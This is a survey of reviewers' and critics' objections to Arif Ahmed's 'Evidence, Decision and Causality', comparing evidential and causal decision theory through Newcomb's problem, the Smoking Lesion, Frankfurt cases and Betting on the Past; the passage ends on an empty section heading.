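# Reviewers' objections to Arif Ahmed's Evidence, Decision and Causality

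## The book, its reviewers and the standard Newcomb problem

*Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) is a book by Arif Ahmed, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, about what makes a choice rational. Most philosophers who write on the question are causalists, who defend causal decision theory (CDT). According to CDT, an agent should choose the option that she can expect to bring about the best results, holding fixed what her choice cannot affect. Ahmed is an evidentialist, who defends evidential decision theory (EDT). According to EDT, she should choose the option that would be the best news about what she wants if she chose it, whether it causes the good outcome or is only a sign of it.

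The two theories nearly always agree, because an act that causes something is usually also a sign of it. Taking an aspirin is a sign that a headache will ease because aspirin relieves headaches. The dispute is about the unusual cases in which an act is a sign of something it does nothing to cause.

Ahmed writes in his preface that causality is "a pointless superstition", but he sets out to show only that it is pointless. He grants that there are causal relations and argues that beliefs about them are no use to someone making a decision. His case consists, he says, "largely of schemes for extracting money" from people who think otherwise.

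### The plan of the book

Ahmed regards EDT as the simpler theory because it doesn't use information about what causes what. If that information never led to a better decision, an agent could ignore it. In most of the book, he therefore looks for cases where EDT and causal decision theory disagree, then argues that EDT gives the better answer in them.

Ahmed begins with realistic cases. Critics of EDT had long pointed to medical examples, such as a lesion that causes both smoking and cancer, in which EDT seems to advise against smoking even though smoking itself does no harm. Ahmed answers with the tickle defence, which says that an agent who already knows her own desires gets no further evidence of disease from acting on them, so EDT and CDT agree. The only realistic case in which he accepts that they disagree is the Prisoners' Dilemma, where each of two players gains by defecting whatever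 the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A player who thinks the other resembles her may treat her own cooperation as evidence that he will cooperate too.

The deterministic cases come next. In Betting on the Past, for example, CDT leads an agent to take a bet she is confident of losing.

The quantum case uses a real effect. A source sends a pair of entangled particles to two detectors, each with a three-way switch and a display that reads yes or no. When the switches are on the same setting, the readings always match. When the settings differ, the readings match only a quarter of the time. Suppose an agent chooses two different settings and bets either on a match, which pays 2 units if it wins, or on a mismatch, which pays 1. On the observed frequencies, the match bet is worth 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 and the mismatch bet 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, so an evidentialist bets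 on a mismatch. A causalist who believes that neither detector affects the other has to reason as though the reading for each setting were already fixed. With three settings and two possible readings, at least two settings must then have the same reading. So for some pair of settings, her credence (her degree of belief, from 0 to 1) in a match must be at least a third, which makes the match bet at least as good as the mismatch bet. She can therefore end up making the bet that is worse on the observed frequencies.

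Ahmed reaches the standard Newcomb problem only in chapter 7. The final chapter is about Ramsey's thesis, the claim that a deliberating agent must treat the acts she is considering as evidentially irrelevant to the past.

### The reviews

Paul Weirich (2015), a decision theorist at the University of Missouri, reviewed the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* on 29 January. He warmly recommends it to all decision theorists and also offers causalists replies to several of its arguments. Some of these replies come from his earlier books. H. Orri Stefánsson (2016) of Stockholm University published an essay review in *Philosophy of Science*. In the same year James Joyce, whose 1999 book contains one of the standard formulations of CDT, reviewed Ahmed's book in the *Journal of Philosophy*.

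In 2021 Wolfgang Schwarz worked through the book chapter by chapter on his own blog, starting with *Reading Evidence, Decision and Causality*. The posts are a specialist's reactions as he reads, without an editor or referee. Schwarz rejects Ahmed's conclusion but shares much of his outlook, including his distrust of metaphysics, so his objections seldom depend on different starting assumptions.

In his short introduction *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021), Ahmed again argues that people make better decisions by attending to what their decisions reveal than by attending to what those decisions cause.

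### The two formulas

Both theories score an option by a weighted average. List the possible states of the world so that exactly one of them obtains, and write Cr for the agent's credence. For an act A and states S:

- EDT: V(A) = Σ Cr(S | A) × value(A and S)
- CDT: U(A) = Σ Cr(S) × value(A and S), where the states are ones that the act cannot affect

Cr(S | A) is her credence in S given that she does A. An evidentialist lets the weights vary with the act, because doing A may be evidence about which state obtains, while a causalist uses the same weights for every act.

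Ahmed attacks David Lewis's version of CDT, in which each state specifies the chance of every outcome given every option. He complains that such states are extremely fine-grained and that CDT is therefore harder to put into practice. Schwarz calls the two theories tied on this point, because he thinks the difference comes from Ahmed's starting point. Ahmed takes as basic a preference relation that compares propositions by their news value, and EDT is easy to reach from there. Had he begun, as Joyce does, with a relation that compares propositions by how good it would be if they were true, CDT would have been easier to reach than EDT.

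Schwarz also denies that CDT needs any special metaphysics of causation. In his preferred version, the agent considers what would be the case if she chose A and what would be the case if she chose B. A finished account of such suppositions may not mention causation. He concedes that EDT is conceptually simpler and that this counts in its favour. Ahmed can use this simplicity as a tie-breaker, but only if EDT handles the disputed cases at least as well as CDT does.

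### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Yesterday a reliable predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty. She knows all this.

| | Opaque box holds $1,000,000 | Opaque box is empty |
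|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Boris Kment, a philosopher at Princeton, works the sums in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* for an agent who is 99 per cent confident in the prediction whichever option she takes. By the EDT formula:

- one-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

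For CDT, let p be her credence that the million is in the box. Nothing she does now can affect that, so the same p appears in both lines:

- one-boxing: 1,000,000p
- two-boxing: 1,000,000p + 1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead for every value of p. The evidentialist's answer hardly depends on the 99 per cent figure either, because with these prizes one-boxing has the higher news value whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent.

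### Dominance

The usual argument for two-boxing doesn't depend on credences. In both columns of the table, the bottom row is $1,000 better. One option dominates another if it gives a better result in every state of the world, and it seems irrational to choose a dominated option.

Nobody accepts that principle without a restriction. A student who dislikes revising would rather not have revised, whether she is going to pass or fail. Not revising therefore dominates, but it would be silly to conclude that she shouldn't revise, because revising bears on whether she passes. The dispute is about what "bears on" means. According to Weirich, Ahmed applies the principle only when the states are evidentially independent of the options, while causalists require only causal independence. The student's passing or failing is neither evidentially nor causally independent of revising, so everyone can agree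 that she should revise. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box are causally but not evidentially independent of the choice, so causalists may use dominance there and Ahmed may not.

Chapter 7 includes the opposite case, in which Ahmed's restriction allows dominance reasoning and the causalist's does not. A medieval soldier can spend what are probably his last thirty florins on armour or on getting drunk. A predictor has told him that he will be dead by the end of tomorrow's battle, and 99 per cent of such predictions come true whether or not the soldier wears armour, so wearing it is no evidence of survival. Under Ahmed's restriction, the soldier can therefore reason by dominance and should drink. A causalist cannot argue that way, because armour still helps keep a soldier alive.

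Weirich, who is not an evidentialist, concludes that appeal to dominance "does not yield a decisive case for two-boxing". That seems right, because each side's restriction on dominance restates its own theory, and a reader who has not yet chosen a theory has no reason to choose either restriction. Kment's position tends to support the same conclusion. He thinks that Newcomb cases support CDT and that some of Ahmed's other cases support EDT. To fit both, he builds a hybrid theory, which requires him to reject the causalists' dominance principle in its general form.

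Causalists have a related argument that puts more pressure on Ahmed. If the agent knew what was in the opaque box, she would take both boxes, whatever it contained. She already knows this about herself, so, as Kment explains, it seems plausible that she should defer to her better-informed self and take both. Evidentialists cannot reply that the better-informed self is simply a causalist, because EDT also favours two-boxing once the agent knows the contents.

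### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer on average. With a 99 per cent accurate predictor, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000, and everyone can see this in advance. One-boxers may therefore ask two-boxers why they are not rich if they are so smart.

According to Weirich, causalists generally reply that a situation can be set up to reward irrationality, and that Newcomb's problem is one such situation. They concede that an agent who expects the problem before the prediction is made should turn herself into a one-boxer if she can, but they still hold that one-boxing is the wrong choice when the time comes.

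The reply that the game was rigged needs more detail, since any loser could say the same. Schwarz's *Why ain'cha rich?* supplies it by comparing the options each player had. A one-boxer who left with $1,000,000 could have taken $1,001,000, while a two-boxer who left with $1,000 could otherwise have had only nothing. The two-boxer took the larger sum available and never had a chance at the million. Ahmed agrees that two-boxing is better given the situation at the time of choice, but says this "looks beside the point". In his view, causalists merely have an intuition that such facts matter, and they hold on to it despite overwhelming evidence that ignoring them is more profitable.

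Schwarz answers that the same kind of evidence would also support the causalist, using a case from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90 per cent of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether her bet will win. Either way, the Red Sox bet is $1 better, since she wins $2 instead of $1 or loses $1 instead of $2. An evidentialist therefore always bets on the Red Sox, and over many games she loses an average of 70 cents a game (0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1). The causalist ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees and gains an average of 70 cents a game.

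Ahmed responds that a return is foreseeable only relative to what the agent knows when she chooses. Once she has heard "win", the Red Sox bet foreseeably pays more. Schwarz accepts this as a definition but asks why anyone should judge decision rules by it. Scoring a rule by its expected payoff at the moment of choice, using ordinary conditional probabilities, amounts to checking whether the rule agrees with EDT, so the argument for EDT is circular.

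Schwarz would compare only agents who face the same box contents, and among those, two-boxers always get $1,000 more than one-boxers. Ahmed considers this comparison in a footnote and objects that causalists cannot justify it without begging the question. Schwarz agrees, but says that Ahmed cannot justify his own comparison without begging the question either. If Schwarz is right, the money argument cannot persuade anyone who is not already an evidentialist, though this would not show that two-boxing is correct.

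### Ahmed's rejoinder from Frankfurt cases

Ahmed later attacked the claim that two-boxers lacked the opportunity to get rich. His *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* (2019) starts from the free-will debate, in which Harry Frankfurt set out in 1969 to refute the principle that a person is responsible for an act only if he could have done otherwise. In Frankfurt's type of case, someone acts entirely on his own while a bystander stands ready to stop him from doing anything else.

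Ahmed uses a version set in the 2008 American presidential election and changes it step by step.

1. Jones votes by pressing M for McCain or O for Obama. Nobody presses M unless a certain pattern has appeared in his brain a few seconds earlier. Black, a neurosurgeon, has put a chip in Jones's brain. If the chip detects the pattern, Black makes Jones choose and vote for Obama. The pattern never appears, and Jones votes for Obama unprompted. Frankfurt's followers say that he had no opportunity to vote for McCain.
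2. Now the chip only keeps a record. Jones does have the opportunity to press M.
3. Black leaves Jones alone but can tamper with the voting machine. If the chip detects the pattern, either button will record a vote for Obama. Jones can press M, but he has no opportunity to record a vote for McCain.
4. The machine pays out money. Pressing O earns $1,000 and pressing M earns nothing. If the chip detects the pattern, Black resets the machine so that either button brings an extra $1,000,000. Jones knows this. He presses O and gets $1,000.

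The last case is a Newcomb problem in which pressing M corresponds to one-boxing. The pattern comes before the choice, so the choice cannot affect it, and pressing O always adds $1,000. EDT favours M as long as Jones's credence that Black has detected the pattern, conditional on his pressing O, is below 0.999. By the same reasoning as in the voting machine case, Jones had an opportunity to press M but none to press it without getting the million. He therefore had an opportunity to get the million, and he cannot excuse getting only $1,000 by saying he did not.

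Ahmed describes a way out for the causalist. She can say that Jones has an opportunity to do something only if, with the causally independent past held fixed, there is an option he could have taken that would have led to his doing it. By this test Jones had no opportunity to get the money, because the pattern had not appeared and pressing M would have got him nothing. But by the same test he could have voted for McCain in the original case, since Black was not in fact interfering. Ahmed claims only that if Black deprives Jones of an opportunity in the voting case, then two-boxers in the money case did have an opportunity to get the money. His argument therefore affects only causalists who accept Frankfurt's description of his own examples, and they need an explanation other than lack of opportunity for why two-boxers end up poor.

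Ahmed also doubts that lacking an opportunity, in the causalist's sense, excuses people. He cites a variant by the philosopher William MacAskill in which the opaque box may hold a wish that would save a million terminally ill children and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. Ahmed thinks it reasonable to blame someone who takes both boxes. The example is persuasive, but this may be partly because the gum is so trivial that taking both boxes looks callous, whether or not it is irrational.

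### A game in which evidentialists end up poorer

Brian Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, turns the money argument around. A fair coin lands, and only a player called Chooser sees it. Chooser announces Up or Down. A second player, Demon, then guesses how the coin fell and wants to be right. Demon has also predicted, almost without error, Chooser's whole plan for heads and for tails. If the plan is the same for both, or if the announcement comes as a surprise, Demon has nothing to go on and guesses at random. Chooser's payoffs are these:

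| Coin | Chooser announces | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, every sensible player announces Up, and Demon knows this. The theories differ only after tails. If Demon has predicted Up for tails, Up is worth 34 on average and Down is worth 22. If Demon has predicted Down, Up is worth 40 and Down is worth 44. An evidentialist assumes that the prediction is right, so she compares 34 with 44 and announces Down. Her announcements then reveal how the coin landed, so Demon always guesses correctly. She gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

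CDT has no single answer here, because neither option is better under both predictions and causalists have developed several rules for such cases. Weatherson uses the one defended by Dmitri Gallow, which amounts to adding up each row. Up totals 34 + 40 = 74 and Down totals 22 + 44 = 66, so someone who follows this rule always announces Up. Demon therefore learns nothing and guesses at random, and the four possible payoffs of 40, 400, 40 and 28 average 127.

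Weatherson designed his game with an earlier exchange in mind. In 2019 Ian Wells published in *Mind* a two-step game in which evidentialists pay to restrict their own later choices and so end up with less than causalists. Ahmed replied in the same journal in 2020 that the comparison was unfair, because at the first step each player knows which theory she will follow later, and so the two have different evidence. Weatherson doubts that Ahmed can consistently give this reply, because in Newcomb's problem, too, the two-boxer expects an empty box and the one-boxer a full one. Weatherson's game avoids the complaint anyway, since after tails all players have the same beliefs about the coin and about what Demon would have predicted for heads.

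Weatherson uses the game to criticize the money argument, not to refute EDT. He replaces the 400 with a variable x to show how fragile the argument is. Someone who follows Gallow's theory then averages (108 + x)/4, which exceeds 42 only if x is above 60. But x is a payoff for heads, where the two theories agree, and it doesn't affect what either theory recommends after tails.

Ahmed could appeal to his account of what is foreseeable. After tails, Down does return more than Up given what the agent knows, and after heads the evidentialist and Gallow's follower make the same announcement. So the evidentialist never takes the option with the lower foreseeable return. But Schwarz found that this standard of comparison presupposes EDT, so an evidentialist who relies on it here cannot also present the wealth of one-boxers as independent evidence for her theory.

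## Whether a choice is evidence about the past: the Smoking Lesion and the agent's point of view

People disagree about what to do in Newcomb's problem, so it is hard to use against either theory. Critics of EDT have therefore looked for cases where nearly everyone agrees on the right choice and EDT seems to favour the wrong one. The best known is the Smoking Lesion.

Susan is deciding whether to smoke. She believes that smoking doesn't cause lung cancer and that the two are correlated only because a lesion tends to cause both. She would rather smoke whether or not she is going to get cancer, but she cares far more about avoiding cancer. According to CDT, she should smoke, since abstaining can't remove the lesion. EDT appears to favour abstaining, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Almost everyone thinks she should smoke.

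### The tickle defence

Ahmed replies that for Susan herself, smoking would not be a sign of the lesion. He relies on two premises:

1. The lesion leads to smoking only through the agent's present desires and beliefs.
2. The agent knows enough about those desires and beliefs that smoking would tell her nothing more about them.

The "tickle" is the urge to smoke, which gives Susan the bad news before she acts.

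In an invented example, half of 1,000 people crave cigarettes. The lesion is common among the cravers and rare among the others, but within each group, smokers and abstainers have it at the same rate.

| | Smokers | Smokers with the lesion | Abstainers | Abstainers with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 who crave cigarettes | 450 | 360 | 50 | 40 |
| 500 who do not | 50 | 5 | 450 | 45 |
| All 1,000 | 500 | 365 | 500 | 85 |

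In the whole population, 73 per cent of smokers have the lesion, compared with 17 per cent of abstainers. Among the cravers, 80 per cent have the lesion whether they smoke or not, and among the others 10 per cent have it either way.

Suppose that everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does, that cancer has a value of −100 and that smoking has a value of 1. If Susan doesn't know whether she craves cigarettes, smoking has a news value of 1 − 73 = −72 and abstaining has −17, so EDT favours abstaining. If she knows that she craves them, smoking has a news value of 1 − 80 = −79 and abstaining has −80, so EDT favours smoking, as CDT does.

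With these numbers, though, she has to be very sure whether she has the craving for smoking to be the better news. Suppose she is 95 per cent sure that she has it. Few cravers abstain, so abstaining would lower her credence in the craving to about 68 per cent and her credence in the lesion to 57.5 per cent. If she smoked, her credence in the lesion would be about 79.6 per cent. Abstaining is then much better news than smoking, and it remains better until she is about 99.8 per cent sure of the craving. If she cared less about avoiding cancer, or more about smoking, she would not need to be so sure.

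### Lesions that bypass desire

Ahmed supports the first premise by arguing that it describes the more plausible kind of lesion. Addictive drugs are a familiar example of something in a person's past that affects what he wants now. But a lesion could instead affect how people reason, making those who had it more likely to find causalist arguments convincing. Susan could then know all her desires and still get evidence from deciding to smoke that she has the lesion, so EDT would favour abstaining.

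Ahmed can say that this lesion is far-fetched. Abstaining is also less obviously a mistake here, because the case now resembles Newcomb's problem, with a lesion in place of the predictor.

Bas van Fraassen suggested another variant, which Schwarz discusses in *Realistic Newcomb Problems* (2021), his post on Ahmed's fourth chapter. In this version the gene also affects whether an intention to smoke results in smoking. Ahmed answers in a footnote that the agent's real choice is then between not smoking and *trying* to smoke. Smoking may be evidence of the gene, but trying to smoke is not, so EDT favours trying. Schwarz agrees.

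### How well people know their own desires

The second premise worries Schwarz more. He sees no good reason why a rational person must fully know her own desires. Ahmed, citing the philosopher Paul Horwich, suggests that an agent could not apply a decision rule without knowing her own credences and values. Schwarz calls this confused, because decision theory requires an agent to choose the act with the highest expected value given her actual beliefs and desires, and she could do that reliably while knowing nothing about them.

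Ahmed's own account of the mind makes his position harder to defend. Earlier in the book he suggests that beliefs and desires are just "a complicated amalgam of preferences", but his axioms for preference do not imply that an agent knows which beliefs and desires her preferences constitute.

Ahmed also suggests that Susan could learn about her desire by deliberating, since she will notice herself becoming confident that she will smoke. Schwarz replies that if she is certain she will smoke, she has already made up her mind, and the news value of abstaining is undefined because she gives abstaining no credence. If she is only fairly confident, smoking would still be further bad news.

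Another of Ahmed's arguments assumes less self-knowledge. Suppose EDT favours abstaining. Suppose also that Susan knows smoking is worse news than abstaining, and that if she abstains, it will be for that reason. Then all she learns from abstaining is that she acts on the news value of her options. She might conclude that she is an evidentialist, but she learns nothing about the lesion. So smoking isn't worse news than abstaining, which contradicts the assumption.

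Schwarz isn't sure he follows this, and tests it with a more detailed case he calls Smoking Lesion 2. The gene causes cancer and, separately, a desire to smoke so strong that people who have it would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. Everyone with the gene smokes. The agent doesn't have the gene but doesn't know this. She mildly prefers smoking and strongly prefers not to get cancer. CDT favours smoking, but EDT favours abstaining, because if she abstains she can be highly confident that she doesn't have the gene.

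Ahmed's argument doesn't apply here because the agent doesn't know that smoking is worse news. Whether it is depends on what she wants most, which depends on whether she has the gene. Schwarz is not fully convinced that the case is coherent, but he thinks that if it is, it counts against EDT even if it is unrealistic, as he expects Ahmed to say. Ahmed can't easily disagree, since he relies on highly accurate predictors in his own arguments against CDT. He could still question whether abstaining is the wrong choice in Smoking Lesion 2. Most people find the right choice obvious in the original case, but they may be picturing a smoker who knows that she wants a cigarette.

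### How far the defence should extend

Ahmed needs the tickle defence to work in medical cases and fail in Newcomb's problem. If an agent's self-knowledge always made her act uninformative about its causes, one-boxing would be no evidence that the opaque box was full, and EDT would favour two-boxing.

Richard Jeffrey, whose version of EDT Ahmed defends, and Ellery Eells both tried to bring EDT into line with CDT. Simon Huttegger later developed a version that uses Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, in which an agent keeps revising her credences about what she will do. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) argues that Huttegger's version cannot reconcile the two theories without further, questionable assumptions. The difficulty is greatest in Death in Damascus, where a man must choose which city to be in and Death has predicted his choice.

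José Luis Bermúdez defends a similar view about realistic cases. In *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a 2018 collection, Gallow explains that Bermúdez thinks an agent in such a case can gather all the readily available information about the prediction before she chooses. She then learns nothing new from her choice, so Cr(S | A) equals Cr(S) for every state and the two formulas give the same result. Ahmed can resist this if the predictor detects something that the agent can't find out in advance, such as how her reasoning will end.

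### Real Newcomb problems

David Lewis argued in 1979 that the Prisoners' Dilemma is a Newcomb problem, and Ahmed does accept that EDT and CDT disagree in some versions of it. In Ahmed's version, Alice and Bob each have $1,000 in front of them and can take it or leave it. Each also receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves the $1,000.

| Alice's payoff | Bob leaves it | Bob takes it |
|---|---|---|
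| Alice leaves it | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Alice takes it | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem, with Bob in the predictor's place. Let p be Alice's credence that Bob does the same as she does, whichever option she takes:

- leaving the money: 1,000,000p
- taking the money: 1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p

Leaving the money has the higher news value when 2,000,000p is more than 1,001,000, that is, when p is above 50.05 per cent, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem. Alice therefore needs only a very slight reason to think that Bob resembles her. According to CDT, she should take the money whatever p is.

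The tickle defence doesn't remove the disagreement, because Alice may think Bob resembles her in how he reasons or carries out decisions, as well as in what he wants. Knowing her own desires doesn't tell her how her reasoning will turn out. People tend to treat their own choices as a guide to other people's, which psychologists call the "false consensus effect". Ahmed argues that this need not be irrational. Causalists gain little from the example because, as Schwarz says, neither cooperating nor defecting is obviously wrong.

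Schwarz thinks that Ahmed's list of realistic cases is too short. A reliable predictor is hard to find, but a person doesn't need one to face Newcomb's problem. She only needs to believe that someone has predicted her choice. He describes an experiment that could produce this belief:

1. A subject swallows a pill, and the experimenter tells her that it stops her forming memories for the next few minutes.
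2. He shows her a transparent box holding $10 and an opaque box holding either $1,000 or nothing. She can take the opaque box or both, and the money goes to her favourite charity.
3. He says that she took the same pill and faced the same choice yesterday. If she took only the opaque box then, it holds $1,000 now. Otherwise it is empty.
4. She has already watched him foresee other people's choices correctly, day after day.

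Those other people could be paid actors, and the story about yesterday could be false, but Schwarz thinks many subjects would still be more than 80 per cent confident that the story was true. With these prizes, EDT favours taking one box if the subject is more than 50.5 per cent confident that the contents match her choice. The experiment therefore seems feasible, at least if people would believe in the pill.

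Religious belief can have the same effect. Some Calvinists believe that God settled long ago who will be saved, and that resisting temptation is a sign of being among them. Schwarz asks whether they don't face a real Newcomb problem. Ahmed discusses them in the book's introduction but leaves them out of the chapter on realistic cases. Gallow reports that Ahmed adds the example of voters in his introduction to the 2018 collection. Someone who goes to the polls gets evidence that like-minded people are going too, although her own vote will almost certainly make no difference.

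### Causation and agency

Ahmed thinks that beliefs about causes are no use in making decisions, so he needs some view of why people have them. One theory that might seem to suit him explains causation in terms of decision. Price, who wrote with Ahmed about Newcomb's problem in 2012, has defended this "agency theory of causation" since a 1993 paper with Peter Menzies. They hold that the ordinary ideas of cause and effect depend on our ability to intervene in the world. In Gallow's summary, C causes E when it would be rational to bring about C if E were all you wanted.

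The theory has the surprising consequence that, in Newcomb's problem, if one-boxing is a good way to get the million, it *causes* the earlier prediction. Causalists and evidentialists could then both take one box. Price and Yang Liu have defended this conclusion.

Ahmed does not hold the agency theory in the book. He credits it to Menzies and Price in the index, and in the last chapter he attacks Ramsey's thesis, which agency theorists draw on.

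The thesis comes from a 1929 paper by Frank Ramsey, who wrote that our present choices are, for us, irrelevant to any past event, although another person can treat them as signs of the past. He called his present action "an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency", and Ahmed takes the title of his last chapter from this phrase.

Price, in *The practical arrow* (2023), illustrates the idea with doughnuts. Suppose that people who grew up in Berlin tend to choose a certain kind of doughnut. An onlooker who sees a woman choose one has evidence that she grew up there. But it would make no sense for her to choose it in order to have grown up in Berlin, even if she had forgotten where she grew up. Choosing for that reason would undermine the usual link between the doughnut and growing up in Berlin.

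Price uses the same test to work out the direction of causation. If parents choose to raise a child in Berlin, the child still tends to crave doughnuts later. If an experimenter gives someone the craving directly, there is no reason to expect that the person grew up in Berlin. So the childhood causes the craving, not the other way round.

This is much like Ahmed's argument that someone who abstains from smoking only because it is good news learns nothing about her lesion. In both cases, the agent's reason for acting breaks the usual connection between the act and the past. But the connection holds in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is good enough to foresee even the choices of people who take one box because it is good news. Ahmed can therefore use the argument in the medical case without accepting Ramsey's thesis in general, and he has to reject the thesis if EDT is to favour one-boxing.

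### The gambling addict

According to Schwarz's *A dutch book against CDT?*, the best argument Ahmed finds for the thesis concerns a gambling addict deciding whether to gamble. The argument is that, while she deliberates, asking what she will do is the same as asking what she should do, so any fact about the past that is relevant to the first question is also relevant to the second. She knows that she has often given in before, but this gives her no reason to gamble now. So, from her point of view, it can't be evidence about what she will do either.

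Ahmed answers that "I will gamble" can express either a prediction or an intention. Her record is evidence for the prediction, but it gives her no reason to form the intention. The argument seems to work only because it switches between the two.

Schwarz says this may be right, but he rejects the argument at an earlier step. When the addict starts deliberating, her beliefs about what she will do depend partly on her record, so the two questions are clearly different. They become closer once she has decided, but even then she may doubt her rationality and expect to do one thing while thinking she ought to do another.

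He also thinks the example is irrelevant, because the addict *knows* her history, whereas an agent in Newcomb's problem doesn't know what the predictor foresaw. She only considers the hypothesis that it foresaw one-boxing. If it did, she will probably take one box, but this gives her no reason to do so. Like Ahmed, Schwarz concludes that Ramsey's thesis is implausible and that nobody has given a good reason to accept it.

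A related dispute is whether someone deciding what to do can have a credence about what she will do. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, list Ahmed among the philosophers who think the case against such credences is weak or plainly wrong. Liu and Price argue that much of the disagreement is about words. Ramsey measured a person's credence by the bets she would accept. But offering Susan $10 if she goes for a walk makes walking more attractive, so her answer doesn't show how likely she thought she was to go. She therefore has no such credence in Ramsey's model, though she could have one in a broader model, and whether to call it a belief or an intention is largely a matter of terminology.

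Even if Liu and Price are right, Ramsey's thesis doesn't follow. The EDT formula uses Susan's credence in a state given an act, and Ramsey said that one can have a credence in q given p without any definite credence in p. An agent could refuse to estimate how likely she is to take one box and still be confident that, if she does, the box is full.

Weirich calls Ahmed's objections to the thesis strong, but points out that CDT is not committed to it. A causalist can agree that one-boxing is evidence of a full box without thinking that this evidence is a reason to take one box. To attack CDT itself, Ahmed needs a further argument, which he bases on a betting case called Psycho Insurance.

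### Whether EDT is really simpler

Ahmed can use simplicity as a tie-breaker where the two theories give the same advice, as they do in the Smoking Lesion if the tickle defence works. Schwarz traced much of that simplicity to Ahmed's decision to start with preferences about news. But those preferences don't settle exactly what an agent's credences are, so Ahmed also has to assume a basic relation of being equally confident in two propositions.

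Schwarz's own version of CDT, which he says needs no special metaphysics of causation, is also incomplete. To work out what would happen if she smoked, Susan has to imagine situations as much like the actual one as possible, apart from her choice. The obvious rule is to keep fixed whatever her choice doesn't cause, but that brings causation back in. Schwarz treats this as only a first approximation, but until someone supplies a better account, Ahmed can fairly say that CDT needs an explanation that EDT does not.

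But EDT has drawbacks too. According to CDT, Susan should smoke whether or not she understands her own desires. To reach the same conclusion with EDT, Ahmed has to assume that the lesion works only through her desires and beliefs and that she knows them well.

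## Betting on the Past and Betting on the Laws

In chapter 5, Ahmed turns from defending EDT to attacking CDT. He uses two cases in which an agent believes that her choice is determined, meaning that the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at one time together settle everything that happens at every other time. If the agent holds both the past and the laws fixed, only one act is possible. To compare two options, a causalist therefore has to let either the past or the laws vary, although she thinks her choice affects neither.

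### Betting on the Past

Alice must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2 now. She is highly confident that her choice is both free and determined.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Let p be Alice's credence in P. By the CDT formula:

- Bet 1: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1
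- Bet 2: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1 is $9 better for every value of p. But if Alice takes Bet 1, P is almost certainly false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is almost certainly true and she wins $1. So EDT favours Bet 2, and Ahmed thinks this is clearly right. Kment agrees, because taking Bet 1 is much like betting that you are not taking it.

Weirich replies that if Alice takes Bet 1 and loses $1, she would have lost $10 on Bet 2. He compares the case to Newcomb's problem with a predictor who never errs. Causalists take both boxes even then, so they can also take Bet 1. The reply is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that taking both boxes is sensible against such a predictor.

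Bet 1 may look worse than two-boxing because it leads to a loss, but giving Alice $10 before she chooses would remove that difference. Neither theory's advice would change, and she would expect to leave with $9 if she took Bet 1 or $11 if she took the other bet. Bet 1 would then look only less profitable than the alternative, as two-boxing does.

### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, also sees a Newcomb problem here. In his version, you would enjoy raising your hand, but you care much more that the distant past was of a kind that leads you to lower it. Such a past amounts to a prediction that you will lower your hand. He thinks you should raise it, because a past of that kind would be good news but you can't do anything about the past. His intuition isn't strong, but it is the opposite of Ahmed's.

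He also suspects that Ahmed's presentation makes Bet 2 look better than it should. If P means only that the past causes Alice to take Bet 2, it may mean just that she will take Bet 2, and not by chance. She could then make P false by taking Bet 1, so P would be under her control and CDT would favour Bet 2 as well.

Ahmed calls this wording approximate and replaces it with a precise one. In the book, he names a particular system of laws and lets P be the proposition that those laws, together with the state of the world long ago, entail that Alice takes Bet 2. P is a claim about the distant past, which she can't control.

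In a 2014 article, however, Ahmed refers to the true laws of the actual world, and Schwarz thinks this phrase is ambiguous. He illustrates the problem with a bet that everything is as it actually is. You can't lose that bet. But if you had bet against it, your bet would have been different from what it actually is, so it seems you would have won. CDT would then appear to advise against betting on a logical truth.

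The puzzle arises because "actual" can mean whichever world the speaker is in, or it can refer to this world even when we discuss others. Readers judge the bet using the first sense, but the counterfactual calculation uses the second. In the first sense, Alice again controls Ahmed's P. Kment stipulates the second sense and still favours Bet 2, so the ambiguity can't be the only reason people find that bet attractive.

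Schwarz's last objection is about how anyone would settle the bets. Ahmed suggests that the bookmaker could watch what Alice does and infer whether P is true. But then Alice is simply paid for her act, since she gains $1 if she takes Bet 2 and loses $1 if she takes Bet 1. A causalist would take Bet 2 without any argument from Ahmed. According to Schwarz, Ahmed replies on page 136 that the example can do without such payments if the agent just cares what the past was like. Schwarz accepts that CDT may then give the advice Ahmed objects to. But readers have to judge this version afresh, and the right choice is much less obvious without the money.

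### A causalist argument for Bet 2

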